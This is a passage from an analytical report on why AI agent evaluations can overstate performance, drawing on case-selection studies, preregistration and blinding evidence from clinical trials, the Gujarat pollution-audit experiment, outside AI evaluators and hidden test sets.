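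Their results also show that a filter that ignores an agent's performance can still raise its measured success rate. About 70% of the requests came with files. A majority of judges considered 35.6% of the attempts at these requests fully successful, compared with 50.7% for requests without files. Attached files often contain private data, so a company might reasonably exclude every request that has one. Here that would have raised the average success rate from 40.1% to 50.7%.

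The rule would also have distorted the comparison between models. Files lowered the weakest models' average marks by 1.3 to 1.5 points out of ten but barely affected the strongest models' marks. A builder with a weak agent therefore gains more from a privacy filter than one with a strong agent, whether or not anyone realises it.

Brueckner and colleagues kept the attempts that stopped early because the model ran out of room for text. Two of the weaker models stopped this way on more than half their tasks, and none of these attempts satisfied a majority of judges. Discarding them as technical faults would have raised the weakest scores most. The refund shop should likewise count a conversation that times out as a failure if customers would experience it as one.

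Keeping nearly every request means including many that have no answer a program can check. Brueckner and colleagues used three language models as judges, which mostly agreed on the order of the nine models but not on how good they were. The strictest judge rated 22.2% of attempts fully successful, and the most lenient rated 48.9% fully successful. No human scored any attempt, so we don't know which judge is closer to a scientist's view. For a team with a fixed pass mark, a difference that large would matter more than most selection effects.

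Lu and colleagues selected their tasks without random sampling. They chose partners with substantial professional work to share, agreed with each one which parts could become separate tasks, and refined the tasks with leading agents over three or four rounds. A company will leave out tasks it has forgotten and may withhold ones it considers confidential. These omissions could raise or lower scores. The emphasis on long pieces of work, such as reports and whole applications, would lower scores if agents do well on the short, routine jobs it leaves out.

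The best agent averaged 64.41 out of 100, ranging from 35.91 in human resources to 83.35 in procurement. The average weights the six fields equally, regardless of how often companies need each kind of work. It is a reasonable summary of the 94 tasks, but a company that mainly wants help with procurement would get a very different figure by applying its own weights.

### What the log can't show

A new agent has no production log to sample. Poore and Trammell suggest estimating how people will use a new system from interviews, user guides and training programmes, then revising the estimate as real data arrive. The refund shop has a better source in the inbox where its staff already answer refund requests. But people may write differently to an AI agent than to a person. Jha and colleagues found that developers' requests to the assistant relied more on unstated context and asked more directly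 for action than the bug reports in public benchmarks, which people write for other people. The shop should therefore treat a sample from the inbox as a first estimate and draw another after launch.

Once an agent is in use, it can change what people ask it. Suppose the refund agent passes 20% of requests involving gift cards and 87% of all others. In January, 10% of requests involve gift cards, so its true success rate is about 80%. Customers learn that it usually fails on these requests and start to telephone instead, and by March only 2% of the agent's requests involve gift cards. A random sample of March's requests would give an expected score of about 86%, above the pass mark, although the agent is no better. To catch this, the shop would have to look at telephone calls and lost customers as well as the agent's log.

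Some requests never reach the agent because other software sends them straight to staff. If a message that mentions a lawyer always goes to a person, the agent's log will contain no such messages. This gap doesn't matter while the rule stays in force. If the shop plans to save money by dropping the rule, it needs to add the staff's queue to the list it samples from.

Replaying old conversations causes a different problem, because the customer's later messages were replies to the older agent. If that agent asked for a photo of the broken kettle and the new one asks for the order number, the recorded reply (a photo) makes no sense. Jha et al. and Brueckner et al. avoid this by using only first messages, but that doesn't test how well an agent handles a long exchange. A language model can play the customer for the rest of the conversation, as in τ²-bench, but then the test again depends partly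 on what its designers imagined.

The records behind a request also change. Meta's developers share a huge, constantly changing codebase, and they can't restore all the tools that went with earlier versions. Jha and colleagues therefore remove the accepted change from the current code and let the agent try to make it again. If later changes conflict with the removal, they drop the task. The refund shop would similarly have to reset old orders to their pre-refund state, and the orders it can't reset may be the ones with the most complicated histories.

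Protecting users' privacy trades off against the quality of the test. Lv and colleagues removed personal details and credentials, had people review every task, and rejected any that they couldn't make safe without changing its meaning. Brueckner and colleagues kept the requests intact but sent users' messages and files to nine outside companies without removing identifying details. The companies had agreed not to keep the data, and the platform's terms allowed its use for evaluation, but nobody asked the users individually for permission.

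The builder can also choose the period. A shop that samples February instead of January may miss the rush of returned Christmas presents. Lv and colleagues repeated their procedure on later sessions and obtained 34 new tasks. On the original 281 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 65.0%. On the new ones, GPT-5.5 led by 71.6% to 61.8%. With only 34 tasks, chance could easily explain the change, but a builder free to choose between the two periods could still have picked the one in which its agent scored better. The shop can prevent this by naming the period before that period begins.

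### Running the agent without letting it act

*Shadow deployment* means running a new agent on live requests alongside the existing system, without showing customers its answers or letting it change anything. The refund shop could do this for a month while its staff keep handling every request, then grade a random sample of what the agent would have done.

This solves several of the problems with old logs. The agent sees each order as it stands when the customer writes, so nobody has to reconstruct it. The requests arrive after the shop has finished building the agent, and they can include the ones that will later go straight to staff. If the agent runs on the shop's own systems, private data can also stay there.

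Conversations are still hard to test from logs. After the first message, the customer is replying to a member of staff. The shop can grade what the agent would have done next at each point, but it can't see where the agent's own questions would have led or whether customers would have accepted its answers. Customers also don't yet know that an AI agent is involved, so the logs don't show whether any would behave differently with one.

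Jha and colleagues object that shadow results aren't reproducible, because both the model's output and the surrounding systems vary between runs. This is a serious drawback for developers who want to compare many versions of an agent. It matters less for an approval, where the shop wants to estimate one version's success rate and can record every request and response.

An A/B test with real customers would fill most of the remaining gaps, but Jha and colleagues note that such tests take weeks and can give users a worse experience. After a good shadow test, the shop could sensibly run an A/B test on a small share of customers with a low limit on refunds. This would reduce the harm, but the result would apply only to refunds below the limit.

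### Do lower scores on real work prove that chosen tests are biased?

A lower score on production tasks does not by itself show that builders' own test sets were biased. The best model in Jha and colleagues' test solved 58.2% of Meta's production tasks, while the top score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%. But the largest group of Meta's tasks is in Hack, a less common language than SWE-bench's Python, and Meta's code is private, so models are less likely to have seen it in training. The tests and the agents' tools also differ. Any of these differences could produce a large gap even if both teams had chosen their tasks fairly.

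Lu and colleagues say their best score of 64.41 reveals a "research-production gap". They tested their agents only on production tasks, so the score shows that those tasks are difficult but not that other tests are too easy. The score is also an average that includes partial credit, so it can't be compared directly with a percentage of tasks solved.

Lv and colleagues compare the kinds of task in public benchmarks and real sessions, but not how often agents succeed in each. On the same scale from 0 to 1, the mix of tasks in SWE-bench differed from the mix in the OpenClaw sessions by 0.615. This is good evidence that a SWE-bench score may not apply to OpenClaw users, but it doesn't show whether the score is too high or too low for them.

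To measure the bias directly, researchers would need to have a builder choose some cases from a log, draw others at random from the same log, and run the same agent on both sets with the same grader. No published study appears to have done this. The closest result comes from *Confidently Wrong*, where a system's large lead over two Claude models nearly vanished on tasks drawn at random. But that result is about a lead over rivals, not a builder's pass rate on its own customers' requests.

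A company with a log could run the comparison itself, but it would need more cases than a typical approval test uses. If the agent passes about 80% of requests and each set has 200 cases, the standard error of the difference is 4 points, so a bias as large as the refund shop's 6.4 points could be mistaken for chance. With 1,000 cases in each set, the standard error falls to 1.8 points, and the same bias would be hard to mistake for chance.

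## Do rules fixed in advance and blind review work?

Even when test requests are sampled at random, staff can still drop cases, adjust the grader or rerun the test afterwards. Preregistration limits this by having staff file the test plan before anyone sees a result, as drug companies do for trials. *Blinding* keeps reviewers from knowing whose work they are judging, or whether it passed. Studies from medicine, psychology and economics suggest that preregistration helps if the plan is detailed and someone checks that people followed it. Blinding seems to help where reviewers have to use judgement, though usually only modestly. Neither corrects an exclusion rule that favours the agent from the start.

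### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, two (8%) did. All the later trials had declared their main outcome in a public register before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

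Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers could have chosen their main outcome after seeing the results, between 48% and 56% of the later trials could have reported a success, depending on whether the 12 include the two that succeeded anyway. That is close to the earlier 57%. The refund shop would have the same freedom if it measured correct refunds, politeness and speed, and chose afterwards which of them the pass mark applied to.

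But other things changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, so new treatments had less benefit to add. The institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out the idea that later drugs were tested against stronger alternatives, because about 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo. They don't claim that registration caused the drop.

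Eighteen of these 25 trials received their first funding before the register opened in 2000, so their researchers can't have registered them at the outset. The fall from 57% to 8% is too large to put down to chance, but a single before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the fall was due to registration.

### Results that just clear the bar

Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. If nobody selects results, the number of results should not jump suddenly at that threshold. Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, looked for a jump in 4,810 drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the largest public register. About three-quarters of the trials had registered by their start date.

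Results were 54% more common just past the threshold than just short of it among trials registered late, but there was no clear jump among trials registered on time. Neither group had a jump for secondary outcomes, which give researchers less reason to select results because they matter less to a drug's success.

An organisation that sees scores from many agents could run the same check. If hundreds of companies use an 85% pass mark and scores of 85% are far more common than scores of 84%, some builders are probably adjusting their tests until the agent passes, though the check wouldn't identify which ones.

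Careful researchers may both register on time and report honestly, in which case registering may not be what makes them honest. Decker and Ottaviani therefore also compared trials from the same sponsor, using only results close to the threshold for statistical significance. Among these, the share of significant results was 10 to 12 percentage points lower in trials registered on time. However, the gap disappeared when they halved the range of results they counted as close, which left them with few trials. Only 9.5% of the eligible trials had published the exact figures the analysis needed. The study is good evidence that people selected results in the late-registered trials, but weaker evidence that registering on time would have stopped them. Oostrom's finding that the sponsor's advantage shrank after registration also suggests that registration helps.

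### Promises to publish, and plans with gaps

Some journals go further with *registered reports*, in which, before any results exist, reviewers assess the plan and the journal agrees to publish the study. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel and colleagues compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

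The gap is large, but it combines at least two effects. A registered report stops researchers from changing the hypothesis to suit the data and journals from rejecting disappointing results. Researchers may also choose the format for ideas they doubt. In *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O’Mahony (2023) compared more similar papers by matching each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers. The registered reports again supported fewer hypotheses, though O’Mahony says that establishing the cause requires further research.

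Ordinary preregistration, without the promise to publish, has a weaker record. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 others on similar topics from the same years. On average, 69% of the results were positive in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. The preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 compared with 116, but adjusting for sample size made no difference.

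Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. Scheel and colleagues counted only the first hypothesis in each paper, while van den Akker and colleagues counted nearly all the reported results in the unregistered studies. Authors probably feel most pressure over their main hypothesis, so including minor results could hide a real effect. It would also explain why only 68% of the results in the unregistered studies were positive.

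How detailed the plan is seems to matter too. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) studied randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals and found no evidence that preregistration by itself reduced the selection of results. Trials that also had a detailed analysis plan showed less of it. If the refund shop registers only "200 refund requests, pass mark 85%", it can still decide later which messages are too garbled to count, how to score a timeout and how many times to run the test.

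Researchers also depart from their plans, often without telling readers. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 preregistered studies from one psychology journal. Two followed their plans completely, one disclosed every departure and nine disclosed none. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* reports that, in a sample from the same journal and period, undisclosed changes were most common in the analysis and the exclusion criteria. A more recent check of brain-recording studies, reported in The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, found that 15 of 92 published papers had fully followed their plans. Its lead researcher, Peter Clayson, doesn't see this as a sign of fraud and suspects that busy researchers give small changes a low priority.

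Small changes to a registered plan can still alter a result. Vieira and colleagues left data from 2020 onwards out of their review of trends in teenage drinking because the pandemic might have distorted them. A published reply, *Declining trends in adolescent alcohol consumption and related harms* (2026), calls this decision reasonable. But the team made it after registering their plan, and it changed the direction of some results, which the article did not mention. The critics learned this from a note in the raw data file.

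### What blinded assessors change

In many drug trials, someone has to judge whether each patient has improved. Knowing who received the drug may influence that judgment. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) reviewed studies that measured this effect as a *ratio of odds ratios*, which compares the benefit that unblinded assessors report with the benefit that blinded assessors report. A ratio below 1 means that unblinded assessors report a larger benefit.

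For outcomes that depend on judgement, the ratio was 0.64. Suppose half of the untreated patients do badly, and blinded assessors find that 44% of treated patients do, an odds ratio of 0.8. Unblinded assessors would report an odds ratio of 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.51, which corresponds to 34% of treated patients doing badly. The drug's apparent benefit would rise from 6 percentage points to 16.

The 0.64 ratio comes from a single study, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.96. Page and colleagues pooled four other studies that mixed subjective and objective outcomes, and found a ratio of 1.01, or almost no exaggeration. One likely reason for the difference is that objective outcomes leave little room for opinion. The single study also compared blinded and unblinded judgements within the same trials, while the pooled studies compared different trials, which can differ in many ways besides blinding.

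In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) later reviewed 47 studies and rated most of the evidence as low certainty.

| Comparison of unblinded with blinded assessors | Ratio of odds ratios | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Within the same trials (three studies) | 0.86 | Moderate |
| Between different trials (12 studies) | 0.82 | Low |
| Between different trials, adjusted for other differences (one study) | 1.04 | Very low |

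The 0.86 is probably the best single estimate, because comparisons within a trial avoid most of the other differences. Savović, Turner and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews*, found a similar figure of 0.87 across 2,443 trials, though theirs covers any lack of blinding, not just that of assessors. But their figure did not differ consistently between deaths and subjective outcomes. An assessor can hardly be mistaken about whether a patient has died, so part of the gap between blinded and unblinded trials probably has another cause, such as differences in how staff treated the patients.

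The refund shop would gain nothing from blinding a program that checks whether $40 reached the right customer. Blinding could matter when reviewers judge whether an explanation was clear or a test case was fair. Suppose 50 of the 200 results need such a judgment, and blinded reviewers would fail 25 of them. If knowing that the work is the new agent's multiplies the odds of a failing verdict by 0.86, unblinded reviewers would fail about 23. If it multiplies the odds by 0.64, they would fail 19 or 20. The agent's score on the full 200 would rise by one to three percentage points. This estimate is rough because the trials compare two groups of patients, while the shop is testing one agent.

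Researchers are supposed to analyse every patient assigned to a treatment, but some use a "modified" version of this rule that leaves certain patients out. Page and colleagues report one study in which trials using the modified rule showed larger benefits (a ratio of 0.80), and another in which trials that lost more than a fifth of their patients showed no exaggeration (1.07). The two studies aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason to look more closely at cases that someone decided to remove than at cases that went missing by accident.

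### A procedure for the refund agent

The shop could apply these lessons as follows:

1. Before the new agent runs, fix the case list, the grader, the exclusion rules, the number of attempts and the pass mark. Give a dated copy to someone outside the team.
2. Have two reviewers apply the exclusion rules to every case before they see any agent's answer.
3. Run the agent on all the cases, including the excluded ones.
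4. Have reviewers check a mixture of passed and failed answers without seeing the grader's verdicts.
5. Keep a record of every run and every removed case, and publish both totals with the score.

If the messages are private, the shop can instead publish a *hash* of the case list, which is a short code computed from the file. Editing the file changes the code, so the shop can later prove that the list is the original one.

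A rule for excluding test cases has to be specific enough for two strangers to apply it the same way. "Too garbled to judge" leaves a lot open to interpretation. It is much clearer to exclude a case when two reviewers, working separately, can't tell what the customer wants, and the shop can then report how often the reviewers disagreed.

The fourth step is necessary because some faults become visible only in an answer. Someone reading a SWE-bench task might not notice that its tests required a function name the task never mentioned. A reviewer comparing a sensible answer with the tests could spot this whether or not the answer had passed.

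Reviewers could check all the failures and an equal number of randomly chosen passes, so that any answer they see is equally likely to have passed or failed. If the agent passes 160 of the 200 cases, they would read the 40 failures and 40 of the passes. If three of those 40 passes should have been failures, the estimate for all 160 passes would be about 12.

The estimate of 12 wrongful passes is based on only three found, so its standard error is about six. A shop whose score is near the pass mark should therefore read all 160 passes, which adds only 120 answers.

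Blinding will be imperfect, because a reviewer who sees a refund go to the wrong person knows that the answer should have failed. Mixing in replies from the old agent and from human staff would help, so that reviewers can't easily tell which replies decide the launch.

The record of runs should include any that the shop abandoned because of a faulty grader, along with the score at the time.

### What a removal log would reveal

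Fixing the rules in advance would not have prevented the shop's original mistake, because staff removed the 120 garbled requests before anyone ran the test. If they had announced a month earlier that they would remove garbled requests, the score would still have been 6.4 points too high.

The shop could have caught the problem with a *removal log*, which would record for each removed request the rule, who applied it, when, and whether the agent handled the request correctly anyway. If a message makes no sense, a polite question back to the customer can count as correct. *From Assistance to Autonomy* (2026), the study protocol for a survey about AI in facial surgery, offers a useful example. It commits to a published table of every departure from the plan, giving the original decision, the change, the reason and the result under the original plan.

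The log for the 120 requests might come to this:

| Reason for removal | Requests removed | Handled correctly by the agent | Score if the shop restores only these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers can't tell what the customer wants | 50 | 10 | 82.8% |
| Several requests in one message | 40 | 12 | 83.9% |
| Order number missing or wrong | 30 | 18 | 85.5% |
| All reasons | 120 | 40 | 80.0% |

The agent handled only a third of the removed requests correctly, compared with 86.4% of the ones that stayed. A manager should therefore ask what will happen to such requests after launch. The live system may send unintelligible messages to staff, which would justify leaving out the first 50. But customers who raise two problems at once will still reach the agent, and restoring the 40 requests of that kind would bring the score below the pass mark, even if every other removal was fair.

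The dates in the log would also show that the staff did not choose cases by their results, since every removal came before the first run. Managers could then discuss the rule without accusing anyone of cheating.

### When the test has to change

A frozen test set goes out of date, since the shop may start selling gift cards or cut its refund period from 30 days to 14. Staff will also find faulty cases later, and it would be silly to keep them just because they were in the plan.

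The shop can make such changes in dated versions. If it finds a fault while testing a new agent, it can report two scores, one under the original plan and one with the correction. Other improvements can wait for the next version. Each version needs its own name and a list of what changed, to avoid the kind of confusion that arose when τ²-bench's maintainers edited tasks without changing their identifiers.

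When a new version comes out, the shop should run both the old and the new agent on both versions. Suppose the old agent scored 80% on the March set and the new one scores 86% on the June set. This looks like a gain of six points, but the missing scores could tell a different story:

| | March set | June set |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 80% | 85% |
| New agent | 81% | 86% |

The new agent is only one point better on either set. The other five points come from the change of test.

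If the old agent scored 79% on the June set instead of 85%, the new agent would be ahead by seven points there and by only one on the March set, so the June changes would favour the new agent. This could be legitimate, for example if the shop had built the new agent to handle gift cards and added gift-card cases because customers now use them. But it could also happen if staff had found the faults by reading only the new agent's failures. Someone would need to read the changed cases to find out which.

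To run the old agent again, the shop has to keep a working copy and give it the current refund policy. Otherwise the agent will fail cases merely because the rules have changed. If the agent depends on another company's model, that company may have withdrawn the model, so the shop should also save the old agent's full answers. It can then at least grade those answers again when it corrects a grader.

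### Have AI developers preregistered agent tests?

It is unclear whether any AI developer or evaluator has preregistered an approval test for an agent in this full sense. A score on a public benchmark is not enough to show it, because the benchmark fixes a list of cases but the developer can still choose how many times to run it, which version of the agent to report and which cases to leave out. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported SWE-bench Verified scores on fewer than its 500 tasks. They may have had good technical reasons, but readers would need a plan dated before the run to know whether the companies chose the omissions in advance.

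Developers have not published internal safety results for most of the agents in the AI Agent Index, so outsiders can't compare those results with a plan fixed in advance. Rules that a developer fixes in advance but keeps private could still improve its own decisions, but customers can't check them.

A developer could preregister a test without revealing an unreleased product by depositing the plan privately or publishing its hash, then releasing the plan with the score. Someone would still have to check that the test followed the plan. Claesen and colleagues checked psychology studies whose public plans had earned badges from the journal, and found that most departed from those plans without full disclosure.

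## Do outside evaluators and hidden test sets work?

Outside evaluators can report much more honestly than a company's usual checkers, but probably only if the company doesn't choose and pay them. The best evidence for this is a large experiment on pollution audits in India. Hidden test sets keep builders from learning the answers, but a builder who knows which kinds of task will be tested can still prepare for those and neglect the rest. Current proposals for checking AI companies differ a good deal on who should pick the test cases.

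### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, some of the dirtier factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Auditors visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a different arrangement during 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the existing system.

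The new arrangement had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a common pool.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

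Late in the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system without warning their auditors. For particles in boiler smoke, these auditors had reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. The auditors had also placed 73% of plants just inside the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, where the colleges found only 19%.

Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limits was 29 percentage points higher in audits under the old system than in the repeat visits. The new arrangement cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued under the new arrangement, with 39% of auditors' smoke readings just inside the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat visits.

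Plants also polluted less when their auditors reported more honestly. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants with the new arrangement, mostly because of lower water pollution. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for large violations. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Part of the difference in average pollution comes from extremely high readings at a few plants in the comparison group, and capping those readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence that the new arrangement made reporting more honest than that it reduced pollution.

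### Why "third party" is not enough

The auditors under the old system also worked for third-party firms. They held technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. Even so, plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, less than the cost of taking the measurements.

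The same audit firms reported differently depending on who chose, paid and checked them, so the researchers had not simply found more honest firms. In 2010, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself across the two years, its reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit under the new arrangement.

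The experiment can't show which of the four parts produced the effect, because every plant in the new arrangement got all four. Testing each part separately would have needed many more plants. Some parts would probably fail alone. With only a fixed fee, a plant could still pick a more lenient auditor the next year, and with only random assignment, it could still bribe the auditor because nobody would repeat the readings.

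Accuracy pay and repeat visits may each have helped. Reported pollution under the new arrangement had been falling, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. Auditors working under the old system reported more accurately after a surprise repeat visit to one of their plants. The researchers did not randomise either part separately, so something else could explain these changes.

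The same team also tested extra government inspections alone. A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), describes roughly doubling inspections at some plants, from two a year to four. Those plants received more citations for violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. The researchers think this is because a citation was still several steps away from a penalty. An accurate test of an AI agent may likewise change little if the builder can launch the agent whatever the result.

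The 80% figure is unlikely to apply to AI. Some of the Gujarat auditors apparently invented readings, and evaluators who depend on a scientific reputation have more to lose from doing so. But outside evaluators can be biased towards a client without committing fraud. Accountants, for example, judged a company's figures more favourably when told that the company had hired them.

### What AI evaluators need from developers

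AI evaluators often need model access, money and test material from the company they are checking. Each of these gives the company some influence over the result.

An evaluator can't test an unreleased model without the developer's consent. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. These limits can bias a result even when the evaluator chooses every test case. An evaluator testing for dangerous abilities may miss something in three weeks that it would have found in three months, and the resulting low score benefits the developer.

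Several companies promised outside evaluators deeper access in September 2026. The following month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. One of Anthropic's conditions for independence is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

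METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the value and limits of such access. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, which is much better than undisclosed removals, but they still have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see.

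OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. The agreements were voluntary, and a company that volunteers for checks can also decide their scope.

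Financial ties between evaluators and AI companies can be a problem even when nobody pays for a particular answer. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators not be owned or governed by AI companies, have no other significant business with them, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

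These conditions would rule out openly purchased reports like those in Gujarat, but an evaluator could still go easy on a company in the hope of being invited back. The letter also calls for companies to use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements, which would make leniency riskier for each evaluator.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems built by Epoch AI. The funding became public in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model's score on the test. Epoch AI later said that OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions, except for a set held back for checking, and had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

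This arrangement doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems or that its score was wrong. Good tests are expensive, and AI companies are among the few organisations willing to pay for them. But outsiders had to rely on a promise about the problems OpenAI could see, while the held-back set required no such promise because OpenAI didn't have it. They also needed to know about the funding to decide how much weight to give the score.

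### What a sequestered test set protects

A *sequestered test set* is a set of test cases that someone else holds and never shows to the builder. The US agency NIST started a voluntary programme of this kind in 2026. Its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a closed environment in which NIST uses common measures and scoring to test models on data their developers have not seen.

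*NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes the programme's two groups of participants. Data providers submit private datasets and tasks, and learn how well leading models do on them. Model providers submit models and learn how they compare with competitors' models. The first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme does not yet test agents that take actions such as paying refunds.

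Separating the two groups helps because an organisation that wants to know which model to use has little reason to choose easy cases. It helps less if a data provider also sells a model or already favours one. When testing is voluntary, developers that expect a poor result can also stay away, so the tested models may be better than the rest.

Keeping a test secret doesn't make it representative. If NIST kept the refund shop's 880 cleaned requests secret, an agent would still score higher on them, on average, than on the requests sent to a shop that receives garbled messages.

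A hidden set also has to stay hidden while the test runs. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the evaluator has to send every question to those computers, where the developer could record it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators need privacy from developers, just as developers need to protect their models from evaluators. The refund agent's evaluator should therefore either run a copy of the agent on its own machines or treat each case as no longer hidden once the agent has seen it.

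### Training for a test you can't see

A developer can prepare for a hidden test without knowing any of its questions. Suppose a company sells its refund agent to many shops, and an outside body tests it on secret cases. Everyone knows the cases cover late parcels, broken goods and double charges, which make up 70% of real requests. The agent correctly handles 80% of these requests and 70% of all others, so its true success rate is 77%.

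The company then trains the agent on thousands of its own examples of late parcels, broken goods and double charges. The agent's success rate on these problems rises to 92%, while its rate on everything else falls to 65%. Its expected score on the hidden test rises from 80% to 92%, but its true success rate rises only from 77% to about 84%. Although nobody has leaked a question, the agent now easily clears an 85% pass mark that it would miss on real traffic.

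Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 paper from Stanford and Harvard, analyse this problem with game theory. They give each task a weight for how much it matters in the world, and define a model's value as its weighted average score:

value = sum over all tasks of (weight of the task × model's score on the task)

The evaluator wants this value to be high but knows about only some of the tasks. It announces how it will test, the developer decides how to train, and then the evaluator runs the test. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer gains nothing by working on anything else. The researchers prove that no scoring rule can guarantee the best result for society when the list leaves tasks out.

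If the evaluator instead draws a task at random from a secret list, the developer does best by working on everything it thinks might come up, with more effort on the more likely tasks. An evaluator who has never thought about gift cards could still get a developer to improve how its agent handles them, if the developer thinks they might be on the list. The method fails if the developer correctly guesses that they aren't.

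Repeated tests make the list easier to guess. Let m be the number of tasks the developer has observed in earlier rounds, N the number of tasks that exist, and B the most that any task's score can differ between two models. Under the paper's assumptions, the value lost because the developer specialises is at most

4B × m / (m + N)

The loss can never exceed B, so this guarantee is useful only while m is below a third of N. With 400 possible tasks, a test that reveals 32 tasks per round passes that point in the fifth round, while one that reveals four per round stays below it for 33 rounds. But a score based on four tasks is much noisier, with a standard error almost three times as large as a score based on 32. The evaluator has to choose between a more precise score and keeping tasks hidden for longer. Once m reaches a third of N, specialising may still do little harm, but the theorem no longer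 limits that harm.

The researchers propose that the evaluator keep looking for missing kinds of task, for example through users' reports of failures, and add them to the list. The faster it does this, the more it can safely reveal. In practice this is slow. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years.

They tested the theory in simulations built from 48 AI systems' answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions. Under random testing, a simulated developer that knew about most of the relevant skills came close to the best result for society, while one facing a fixed published list did not, however long the list was. No real company took part, so the simulations show that the argument is consistent but don't show how strongly real developers would respond. Companies may also misjudge what a hidden test contains, or lack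 the data to train for everything it might contain.

The researchers acknowledge that secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking a test for faults. Critics were able to find lenient and overly strict tests in SWE-bench's successors because the tasks were public. An evaluator can get some of the benefits of both secrecy and outside review by publishing each set of cases after retiring it.

### Who would pick the cases?

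Several recent documents describe how outsiders should check AI developers. The most detailed, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how far a reader can rely on an audit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published a report on how its member companies use outside assessors. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government AI institutes, issued advice for outside evaluators. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators working inside a company try to verify or disprove its safety claims.

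| Approach | Who picks the test cases or evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor, who runs its own private tests for a few weeks | The auditor takes most company statements on trust |
| AAL-2 | The auditor, who also reruns a sample of the company's tests over several months | Problems outside the sample can go unnoticed |
| Frontier Model Forum, "confirmation" | The developer | A flattering test can give the same flattering result twice |
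| Frontier Model Forum, "robustness" | The assessor | The developer decides when to bring in the assessor, and how deeply |
| International Network | The makers of existing tests, with the evaluator choosing among them | Suitable tests may not exist, and models may have trained on public ones |
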